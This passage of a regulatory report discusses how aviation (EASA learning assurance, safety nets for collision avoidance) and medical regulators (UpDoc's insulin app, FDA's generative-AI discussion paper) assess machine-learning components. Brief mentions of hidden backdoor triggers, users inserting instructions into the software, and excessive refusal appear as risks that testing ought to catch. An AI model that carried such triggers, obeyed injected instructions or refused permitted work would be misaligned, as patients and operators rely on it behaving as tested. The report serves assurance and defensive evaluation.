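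| Following a customer's instructions to the software | Either general model | Only if a customer in the sample tried it |
| Misbehaviour outside the labelling task | Fine-tuned general model | No |
| A hidden trigger | Any of the three | Almost never |

A larger random sample is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If one email in 1,000 is in Polish, 37% of random samples of 1,000 emails will contain none. The shop would do better to collect or write a few dozen emails of each worrying kind, including reports of danger, foreign languages and attempts to instruct the software, and report those results separately from the 98% figure. For a fine-tuned model, it can also use a method from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which tests each model before and after fine-tuning and compares the change with that of a model trained on harmless examples. Hidden triggers are harder to test for, because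 a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it.

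## Aviation certification of narrow machine-learning components

Even a large test sample is unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger or a failure that occurs once in a million cases. Aircraft makers similarly can't run test flights long enough to observe failures that should almost never happen. Aviation regulators therefore ask how engineers built a component as well as how it performed. For a trained component, that includes where its training data came from, which a company using someone else's language model usually can't say.

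### From traceable code to learning assurance

For ordinary aircraft software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The component's development assurance level determines how much evidence they need. The levels run from A, for components whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety.

A neural network can't be traced in this way, because training sets all its numbers together and no single number implements a requirement. There are still reasons to use such networks in aviation. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions seeing in poor visibility and predicting flight paths, which are hard to do with conventional engineering.

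The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed an alternative called learning assurance. In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA defines this as the planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The work must also give adequate confidence that the component copes well enough with new data and disturbances. The concept paper is guidance and not yet law.

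For now, EASA intends to accept trained components only where a failure would do limited harm.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | No | No |
| B | Hazardous | No | No |
| C | Major | Yes | No |
| D | Minor | Yes | Yes |

Supervised learning uses examples labeled with the correct answers, and unsupervised learning uses unlabeled examples. EASA attributes the limits to its lack of operating experience and to the lack of a settled way to show compliance with some objectives at the highest levels.

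EASA also classifies systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist a person who makes the decisions, Level 2 systems can act under a person's full oversight, and Level 3 systems act with remote supervision or none. Issue 2 covers Levels 1 and 2.

### What the maker of a runway-sign classifier would have to show

A runway-sign classifier identifies the signs beside runways and taxiways in pictures from a camera on the aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) cite one in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* as an example of machine learning that fits conventional development assurance up to level C.

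The maker of such a classifier would start by defining its operating conditions. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the trained component. The operational domain might be taxiing in daylight at airports with standard signs. The ODD adds conditions that affect the network, such as image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The required range for one condition can depend on another, so the classifier might have to read signs from 60 metres in clear weather but only 30 in heavy rain. EASA allows the ODD to be wider than the operational domain in a few respects, because training on harsher conditions can improve performance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains, and proposes a framework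 for doing so.

The maker then has to specify how accurate and detailed the pictures in its data must be, how people label them, and how to protect them from corruption. It must be able to trace each picture from origin to final use. The collection has to be complete and representative of the ODD, so a thousand pictures from one airport in sunny weather would not be enough. The maker also needs separate sets of pictures for training, for comparing versions and for the final test, though EASA might tolerate some overlap between them at low criticality.

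After training, the maker has to show that the network works on pictures it has never processed. Christensen and colleagues summarise the objectives as a numerical bound on how much worse the network could do on new data, tests against a formal specification, and evidence of stable behaviour across the entire ODD, including its extremes.

The network then has to run on the aircraft's hardware, where the maker must verify it again. EASA draws the process as a W, in which the first V covers the data and learning and the second covers the implementation. In service, the system has to check that conditions are still inside the ODD, detect unfamiliar inputs, monitor its own performance and record data for accident investigators. Strict version control ensures that only tested and approved models reach the aircraft.

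### From errors per picture to risk per flight

A classifier's safety depends on how its errors are distributed as well as on its accuracy per picture. Suppose it misreads 1% of pictures and the camera takes 50 pictures of each sign. If the errors are scattered, with at most a few per sign, a majority vote over each sign's 50 pictures removes nearly all of them. If the errors instead occur because low sun spoils every picture of one sign in 100, the vote removes none.

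The limit that matters is also in different units. European guidance for large aircraft allows a failure with major effects no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Suppose an aircraft passes 20 signs on a one-hour flight, and the crew fails to notice one misreading in 100. If *e* is the share of signs that the classifier misreads, the limit requires

20 × *e* × 0.01 ≤ 0.00001

so *e* can be at most one in 20,000. By the rule of three, the maker would need about 60,000 independent signs without an error to support that figure.

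A second check makes this much easier. If software compares each reading with the aircraft's position on an airport map and catches 99% of the misreadings, *e* can be as high as one in 200, and about 600 signs read without an error would be enough. But the maker also has to support the 99% figure, which takes about 300 misreadings, all caught by the map check, and has to show that the check and the crew don't fail on the same signs.

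For ordinary software, engineers rely on the development process rather than estimating an error rate. But a trained classifier makes some errors even when it works as designed, so the safety assessment has to include its error rate.

### Safety nets

At the highest assurance levels, testing a sample isn't enough. Christensen and colleagues study one alternative, for the same collision-avoidance problem for which other work at the German Aerospace Center defined and covered an operational design domain (ODD).

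ACAS X, the next generation of collision-avoidance systems, chooses its instructions from a table that engineers calculate in advance. The table lists the best instruction for each combination of distances, angles, speeds and times. A simplified horizontal version has five instructions: no action, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The original table fills hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in far less space, but it will get some entries wrong, and a wrong entry could turn the aircraft towards the one it is supposed to avoid.

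A safety net fixes those entries as follows:

1. Engineers train a network to reproduce the table.
2. They run it on every entry and compare the results.
3. They store each entry that the network gets wrong in a small table of exceptions.
4. In flight, software looks in the exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

The combined system matches the original table at every point regardless of the network's accuracy, because a less accurate network only needs a longer list of exceptions. The best designs that Christensen and colleagues found had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 nodes and reproduced at least 97% of the entries. With the exceptions added, the horizontal system was almost 1,000 times smaller than its table, and the vertical one was more than ten times smaller.

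The system is guaranteed to agree with the table, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether the table gives good advice. It also applies only at the points in the table, and a real encounter will usually fall between them. An earlier safety net used formal verification to cover the gaps, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. The tables for the real ACAS X are up to 10,000 times larger than those in the study, so making the system work at full scale is a separate task.

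Engineers can build a safety net because the inputs form a finite grid and the engineers already have the right answer for every point on it. The short list of five instructions, which resembles the shop's five labels, isn't what makes this possible. The shop could keep a list of the emails its model has mislabelled, along with the right labels, but the list would rarely help because customers hardly ever send the same email twice.

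### Rules and standards in progress

On November 10, 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in Level 1 and Level 2 systems, and EASA will extend it later to other techniques, including generative AI, so it does not yet cover language models.

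A second proposal, due in 2026, is meant to apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. It had not appeared by September 10, when Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had yet to respond to comments on the first proposal. The comment period had closed in March.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper for comment. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the proposal's opening chapters, reports that large language models are now in scope. It says the proposal cautiously begins to allow off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of performance.

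The essay also reports that EASA restricts the paper to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific jobs in defined contexts, and considers artificial general intelligence impossible to certify at present. A general language model constrained by a schema, such as one that can only return one of five labels, might count as narrow if EASA assesses the deployed system, but this is less clear if it assesses the model itself.

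Industry is writing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing and certifying aircraft and ground equipment that uses machine learning. The work is done by a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development, and the committee's page at EUROCAE lists a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026.

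Airlines are exploring language models before the rules are in place. According to EASA, the Lufthansa Group presented its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model at an EASA event in 2025.

### A prompted language model against EASA's objectives

The closest aviation counterpart to the shop's inbox is an airline's safety office. Pilots and mechanics send it written reports of anything that went wrong, and someone has to judge how serious each one is. EASA lists automatic risk classification as an example use in Issue 2, and Ryan describes a competition in which a system for analysing safety reports was a finalist.

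Suppose an airline gets 100 reports a day and has a prompted language model assign each to one of five risk categories, the highest being "urgent". A mask prevents any other output. The airline runs an open-weight model on its own computers and never changes it, but the model's developer hasn't disclosed the training data. The table compares this classifier with the main objectives in Issue 2, which wasn't written for language models. The codes are EASA's, and the verdicts are judgments that a regulator might disagree with.

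| Objective | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for every step of learning (DA-01) | Not met | The developer trained the model before the airline chose it, and hasn't documented the steps |
| Requirements for the component (DA-02) | Met | The airline can state the accuracy, security and output format it needs |
| ODD parameters (DA-03) | Met with effort | Software can check a report's length and aircraft type, but not reliably what it is about |
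| Quality of the test data (DA-04) | Met with effort | Safety officers have to label a large sample of recent reports |
| Quality of the training data (DA-04) | Not met | The airline can't trace the data or show that they are representative |
| Requirements for preparing inputs (DA-05) | Met | Ordinary code inserts each report into a fixed prompt |
| Preliminary architecture (DA-06) | Met | The airline can document the model, the mask and the software around them |
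| Validation of the requirements (DA-07) | Met with effort | Specialists can review the stated conditions, but can't be sure they cover every kind of report |
| Bound on errors with new data (LM-04) | Met with effort | The test sample supports a bound, but only for similar reports |
| Stable behaviour across the whole ODD | Not met | The airline can test some rewordings of a report, but not all of them |
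| Verified implementation | Met with effort | The airline has to fix the serving software and chips as well as the weights |
| Explanations for engineers and investigators | Not met | A reason that the model writes may not reflect how it computed the label |
| Monitoring and recording | Met with effort | Logging is easy, but detectors miss many out-of-scope texts |

The schema fixes the output format and makes it possible to count mistakes with code. This helps with the requirements, the architecture and the error bound, but not with the four objectives that the classifier fails.

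Freezing the model makes it easier to meet EASA's objective that test data be independent of the training data. The airline doesn't have the training set, so it can't search for overlap, but it can test on reports written after the model's release, which can't have been in that set. If the airline rented a model that the supplier kept updating, it would lose this advantage, and it probably couldn't verify the implementation either.

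Under Issue 2, EASA lets an applicant using outside data treat a later stage as the data's origin, provided that the applicant explains how others managed the data up to that point. An airline could try this with a model whose developer has published the whole training set and a record of how it was made. If the training set is undisclosed, the airline cannot give that explanation. It could fine-tune the model on its own well-documented reports, but those would account for only a tiny part of what the model has learned. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) maintains that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it.

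### The strongest case for approval

The airline's best chance is to give the model a job where a wrong label does little harm. Suppose safety officers already read all 100 reports within 24 hours of arrival and will continue to do so. The model's labels only determine the order in which they read them. If an urgent report is wrongly ranked last, it waits up to 24 hours, as it could have before.

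This arrangement might not need full approval. For AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work, EASA suggests that qualification may be unnecessary if someone fully and independently verifies the outputs. The officers check every label, but a strict regulator could object that they check it too late, because the label has already determined how long the report waited. The airline would then need to qualify the tool, though presumably at a low level.

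The officers must also actually check the model's labels. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and an officer who first sees the label "minor" may read the report less carefully. The airline could hide the labels until the officers have chosen their own, which would also give it a steady supply of labelled reports but would not save any reading time. If the airline lets officers skip the reports the model labels minor, they no longer verify all of its output, and the argument for leaving the tool unqualified fails.

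If the airline wants to save that time, it needs an independent monitor. A word search could send any report that mentions smoke, fire or an engine shutdown to an officer, whatever the model's label. If the model misses 2% of urgent reports and the search catches 80% of those, both miss only 0.4%. The 80% has to be measured on reports that the model missed, since these may be the oddly worded ones that a word search misses too. A small classifier trained on the officers' labels would probably be a better monitor than a second language model.

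Before relying on the model, the airline could run it silently alongside the officers. The essay on Issue 3 mentions such "shadow operations" as a way to gather evidence from service. A year of them would cover 36,500 reports, but if only 1% are urgent, just 365 would test whether the model catches urgent reports. Even if it caught them all, the airline could claim only that the model misses fewer than about 0.8% of urgent reports. That may be good enough for ordering a pile of reports, but it falls far short of what is needed for a decision on which a flight depends.

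According to the same essay, EASA also proposes in Issue 3 that a system that makes flying safer overall could have its assurance level reduced by one, within firm limits. Issue 2 rules out any reduction for trained components. An airline that wanted the reduction for a language model would first have to show the safety benefit.

### Size, provenance and open inputs

Size is the least important of the three obstacles for the safety office. A standard inequality from learning theory shows why. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

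true error ≤ measured error + √[(ln *k* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*]

where *n* is the number of labelled examples and *k* is the number of candidate models from which the developer chose by using those same examples. It is cruder than the binomial bound, but it makes the role of size visible.

Suppose the airline has 3,000 recent reports and sets *δ* at 5%. A frozen model with a fixed prompt is a single candidate, so *k* is 1 and the last term is 2.2 percentage points, regardless of how many parameters the model has. If the airline tries 20 prompts on the reports and keeps the best, the term rises to 3.2 points. But if it trains a network on the same reports it uses to measure the error, *k* is the number of networks that training could have produced. Even for a tiny network with 10,000 parameters of 16 bits each, the term is then about 430 points, which is useless, so having a fresh test set matters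 far more than having a small model.

Larger networks are harder to prove properties about and to fit on aircraft hardware. Christensen and colleagues describe Reluplex, a tool that proved ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size. A language model with four billion parameters takes up about two gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, which is four times the memory of the flight management computer.

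For a low-criticality office tool, the main obstacle is the provenance of the training data. It accounts for two of the four failures in the table. A smaller model wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem, because with an encoder like BERT, the airline would still have to trace the general text used to pretrain it.

The best reason to require a record of the training data, even when test results are good, is that it makes it possible to look for hidden triggers. For language models, though, there is some case for relying on tests instead. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so a complete list of sources would be much weaker evidence than it is for 50,000 pictures of runway signs. It is also unclear what it would mean for novels and cooking forums to be representative of safety reports. If EASA does allow off-the-shelf models at low criticality based on their measured performance, it will in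 effect have accepted that tests can replace some of the evidence about training data.

Open inputs are a more lasting obstacle than model size or provenance. The airline could solve the other two problems by replacing the language model with a small logistic regression, trained from scratch on its own labelled reports so that every example is traceable. But it still couldn't show stable behaviour across everything that a pilot might write, and a sample of reports would be poor evidence at level A or B, where EASA doesn't yet accept any trained component. To get the kind of guarantee that a safety net provides, the airline would have to replace the written report with menus and measured values, which would remove most of the reason for using a language model.

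## Medical device regulation and a cleared insulin product that uses a language model

An insulin app from UpDoc lets patients report their blood sugar in their own words, the kind of open input that is so hard to certify in aviation. Fixed rules then calculate the dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared the app for sale on December 23, 2025. Very little of the published evidence concerns the language model.

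### A conversation that gathers data and rules that set the dose

Patients who start insulin for type 2 diabetes usually need several dose changes before their blood sugar settles in the target range. UpDoc's app makes these changes between visits. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients, and a cloud application with two parts, a conversation service and a clinical service. The product works in four steps:

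1. A clinician enters a plan with the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, insulin taken and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. A connected meter can also send the glucose readings.
3. The clinical service applies the clinician's rule to these data and calculates the next dose.
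4. The patient receives the new dose or, where the plan calls for it, an instruction to eat something sweet, contact the clinician or seek medical care.

The product has a deterministic core, with the language model at the edges. The clearance letter and attached company summary (FDA, 2025) list further limits. The dose can change by at most 20% at a time unless the clinician sets a different limit. It can increase at most once every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and repeated decreases trigger a clinician review. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

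The two FDA documents refer only to a conversation service with voice and chat, and neither mentions a language model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, identifies the product as a narrow, clinician-supervised use of a language model.

### The evidence FDA reviewed

UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The comparison device was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator for the same kind of patient, in which the patient types in the readings. FDA had to decide whether UpDoc's product was as safe and effective as an existing calculator, which is a much narrower question than whether a language model can manage diabetes.

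The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability evidence, and did no clinical testing. The software documents traced each intended use to the function that implements it, much as engineers do for ordinary aircraft software. In the usability studies, patients and clinicians showed they could carry out the critical tasks safely. FDA's summary does not give the number of participants or their error rates.

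| Step | What performs it | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the plan | Clinician | Usability study |
| Recording glucose and symptoms | Conversation service, keypad or connected meter | Usability study, with no error rate for speech or chat |
| Calculating the dose | Clinical service | Software tests and traceable requirements |
| Giving the patient the dose | App or conversation service | Usability study, with no error rate for speech or chat |

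FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes that a manufacturer may make later without a new submission. UpDoc's plan covers default settings and clinical definitions, supported insulins, dosing options, the app's appearance and languages, and ways of entering data. Every change must keep the insulin dosing logic deterministic, leave the core clinical decisions unchanged, and pass all the company's tests.

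These conditions suit a calculator better than a language model. The plan treats adding Spanish or Mandarin as a user interface change, like new icons, but for a language model each new language brings a new population of inputs with its own error rate. A 100% pass rate is also weaker evidence for a model, which could correctly record 300 out of 300 spoken readings and still have a true error rate of 1%. The plan requires data from new sources to match manually entered values exactly. That is reasonable for a connected meter, but no speech interface can be guaranteed to do it.

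The plan does not list replacing the language model, although a supplier may update a rented model. UpDoc has to determine whether each change outside the plan requires a new submission.

### If the conversation records the wrong number

Suppose a patient who takes 30 units of insulin gives a glucose reading of "one fifteen", and the conversation service records 150 instead of 115. With a target range of 80 to 130 mg/dL, the true reading calls for no change in dose, but when the clinical service correctly applies its rule to 150, the result may be an increase.

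The limits keep the damage small at first, because the dose can rise to 36 units at most. The rules can also average several readings. For example, two correct readings of 115 and a wrong one of 150 average 127, which is still within the range. A systematic error is worse, because if the service misheard the patient every morning and the plan allowed an increase every three days, four increases would bring the dose to 62 units in under two weeks, unless the clinician's maximum stopped them sooner. But in practice, the patient's blood sugar would fall as the dose rose, and a correctly recorded low reading would bring the dose down again.

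An error in the other direction may be more dangerous. If the patient says "sixty-five", which is too low, and the service records 165, the app will not tell the patient to eat something sweet. Limits on dose changes do not protect against missing advice. The lock for unfamiliar symptoms has a similar weakness, because it works only if the service records "a bit wobbly this morning" as a symptom.

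The conversation can also introduce an error after the calculation, since patients can receive their instructions through it. If the model turned 16 units into 60, the dosing rules would not catch the mistake, though the patient could check the app's record of the current instructions. The safest design would always display the calculated number directly. Hoang used this approach to remove the corrupted flight data from a travel assistant.

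People make typing errors too, and FDA had already accepted that risk with d-Nav. Speech and chat change that risk if they produce more wrong readings than a keypad, or different kinds. FDA's documents do not give an error rate for either kind of input or mention whether the app reads a number back for confirmation. A developer could largely avoid the problem by taking readings only from a connected meter, but then patients without one could not use the product.

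The published evidence therefore supports the claim that, for adults with type 2 diabetes, the product turns the recorded data into the dose the clinician's plan prescribes. This claim covers the middle of the process. It specifies a task, conditions and a standard, and it holds whatever model runs the conversation. A claim about the whole product, from the patient's words to the dose the patient takes, would also need an error rate for the conversation.

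### Whether UpDoc was the first

UpDoc promotes its clearance as a first for this kind of AI. The trade publication MedTech Dive, in an article on FDA's plans for generative AI, reported that no medical device on the market uses it in a regulated way. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, told the publication that FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. The article quotes UpDoc's chief executive and describes the company as using agentic AI, but does not mention the clearance.

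Both statements can be true if the spokesperson meant devices whose reviewed function is generative. FDA cleared UpDoc's product as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation whose name refers to predicting lung function, and the calculation isn't generative. Innolitics describes what FDA cleared as a conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside. The spokesperson may also have overlooked the product, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, UpDoc may well have the first cleared device that contains a language model, but FDA's clearance is not a finding that the model is competent.

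### FDA's risk grid

On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices whose function a company can't easily limit to a fixed calculation. The paper is not guidance. It makes no policy changes and does not address whether FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses, according to the agency's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

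DHInsights quotes the paper's central concern, which is that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI. FDA first considers how to rate the risk of such a device. One axis of its proposed grid measures how directly the software acts:

- information that doesn't direct the user to do anything, such as a heart-risk score;
- information that directs action, such as advice to seek emergency care;
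- action under a clinician's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

The other axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. In the paper's examples, as Innolitics reports them, advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding a line such as "talk to your doctor" does not make directive advice less directive. Products for patients may rank higher than products for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise a mistake.

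UpDoc's product gives advice on adjusting long-acting insulin, which is one of the paper's high-risk examples even though it is only information. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), an analysis on a law firm's blog, compares the grid with an existing standard that rates the probability and severity of harm, since less oversight makes harm from a wrong output more likely. But oversight is only one influence on that probability. A rule-based calculator and a chatbot that recommend the same insulin doses to the same patients would apparently occupy the same place on the grid, even though the calculator is far more predictable. If FDA wants to encourage deterministic cores, it will have to reward them elsewhere, for example by requiring less testing.

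### Testing a device somewhat like a doctor

The paper's main proposal is competency assessment, which FDA's press release describes as inspired, at a high level, by how physicians are trained and evaluated. Nobody can test an open-ended device on every possible conversation, just as no examiner tests a doctor on every possible patient, so FDA would sample the device's abilities with non-clinical benchmarks and then confirm the results in more realistic settings. The manufacturer would have to test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, and could not rely only on scores for the underlying general model.

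The paper lists ten elements for benchmarks, and a developer would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. The table shows five of them, based on Innolitics' account, with illustrative tests for an insulin app.

| Element | What FDA would want to probe | Possible test for an insulin app |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Escalating too rarely, too late or too often | A patient mentions sweating and confusion in passing |
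| Keeping within scope | Adversarial prompts, inserted instructions, emotional pressure, gradual drift and excessive refusal | A patient pleads for advice on a relative's type 1 diabetes |
| Handling numbers | Unit conversions, dosing calculations and implausible values | A patient reads out 6.4 from a meter that uses other units |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, changed input order and long conversations | A patient gives one reading in 20 different wordings |
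| Performance across groups | Dialects, accents and levels of literacy | Speakers with different accents say "one fifteen" |

The other five cover expressing uncertainty, clinical knowledge, gathering information, communication, and the planning and use of tools by agents.

The scope element comes closest in the paper to testing an operational design domain. It counts excessive refusal as a failure, so a developer can't pass by making the device decline nearly everything. The reproducibility element covers repeatability and invariance. A conversation has to be tested for both, whereas a deterministic calculator is automatically repeatable.

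Benchmarks may miss problems that arise with real users, so FDA adds clinical confirmation. The paper lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

1. running the device on records of real patients;
2. shadow deployment, in which the device processes live cases but nobody uses its outputs for care;
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients;
4. clinicians' assessments of the device's handling of real cases;
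5. a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Not every device would need the last of these. Shadow deployment could be simple for an insulin app because glucose meters keep their own logs, so code could compare what the conversation service recorded with what the meter measured.

FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers would repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. According to MedTech Dive, a pilot called TEMPO already goes further for some products by letting companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization. One of these companies provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

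The paper suggests a voluntary, confidential file for devices built on someone else's model. In it, the model's developer would tell FDA about the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to announce updates. This could fill some of the gaps in provenance that would concern an aviation regulator. But FDA notes that model developers have little incentive to disclose such information, and Innolitics points out that a file would not authorize the model for any use.

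### Sampling competence or narrowing the device

UpDoc's clearance and the discussion paper show two ways to support a competence claim. UpDoc narrowed the part of the product that makes the dangerous decision until the kind of evidence used for ordinary software was enough. Competency assessment leaves the device broad and tests a sample of what it can do.

Sampling has the clear advantage that it can apply to products whose rules nobody can write down, such as one that interviews a patient about an unexplained cough. A narrowed product excludes much of that work. For example, when a symptom isn't in the clinician's plan, UpDoc's app locks and sends the patient to a doctor.

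The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks. An exam works for people partly because their abilities tend to be correlated, so a doctor who handles 200 varied cases well can probably handle similar ones. Language models are less consistent, as Usman's experiments with two kinds of document showed. A device could pass a test on chest pain and fail when the same complaint is worded differently. If the benchmark is public, its answers may also have been in the model's training data, as the paper acknowledges.

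The two approaches work better together. Once a product has a deterministic core, only the abilities outside that core still need to be sampled, and they are much easier to score. A simple comparison can show that a glucose reading is wrong, whereas clinicians have to judge whether an interview about a cough was thorough. For outputs with no single right answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. UpDoc's conversation service could therefore be given a small competency assessment at modest cost, and the results would fill the largest gap in its public evidence.

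### Acceptance criteria and other objections

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026.

Lenz published the most basic criticism separately in September. A manufacturer normally derives acceptance criteria from its product's design requirements. The paper calls for the manufacturer to set these criteria in advance, but it doesn't discuss how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary and whose model may keep changing. Lenz suggests that this question should come before any discussion of risk grids and tests. Sample sizes are also unsettled, and FDA has asked for suggestions.

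For a narrow product, a developer can work out a pass mark from the harm it wants to prevent. Suppose UpDoc decided that recording errors may cause an unjustified dose increase in at most one check-in out of 10,000. The dosing rules are deterministic, so its engineers can feed them thousands of wrong readings and count how many lead to an increase. If one in ten does, the conversation service may record at most one reading in 1,000 wrongly. By the rule of three, about 3,000 independent readings without an error would support that rate. The readings must come from many speakers, because testing one person would show little about how the service handles other accents. Developers can't calculate a pass mark this way for empathy or diagnostic completeness, both of which the proposed benchmarks include.

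The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the idea of general competency. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and developers of general models, wants FDA to evaluate performance on specific tasks under defined conditions of use and to identify where a system is unreliable. This is very close to asking for a bounded competence claim. FDA's proposal already ties the choice of tests to a device's intended use, so the disagreement may be partly about the term "general competency."

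The Chamber also complains that manufacturers and reviewers can't use the grid to classify devices consistently, because the line between informing patients and directing them is unclear. If requirements rise sharply at each line, companies may design products to stay just below it instead of reducing the actual risk. The Chamber asks for worked examples and for requirements that rise gradually. It also opposes treating a product as riskier simply because patients use it, and argues that the safeguards between the output and a clinical decision should count instead. A deterministic core could be one such safeguard.

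Other critics are more concerned with responsibility and law. According to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026), groups representing healthcare providers want FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best placed to evaluate it. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts have doubts about FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that FDA's paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device.

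Opinions differ on trading premarket evidence for monitoring. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, strongly supports it. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is true, but patients are then exposed to those failures while the evidence accumulates, as in the later stages of Utah's acne pilot. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

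FDA has not yet turned the comments into rules. *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (RAPS) reports that American and British regulators discussed their plans at a Boston conference in October. On November 3, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) still described an FDA policy as planned. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. When FDA first considered rules for AI devices, it published a discussion paper in 2019 and the main guidance years later. In the meantime it set policy through individual decisions, including the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, so for now developers may learn more from clearances like UpDoc's than from the current discussion paper.
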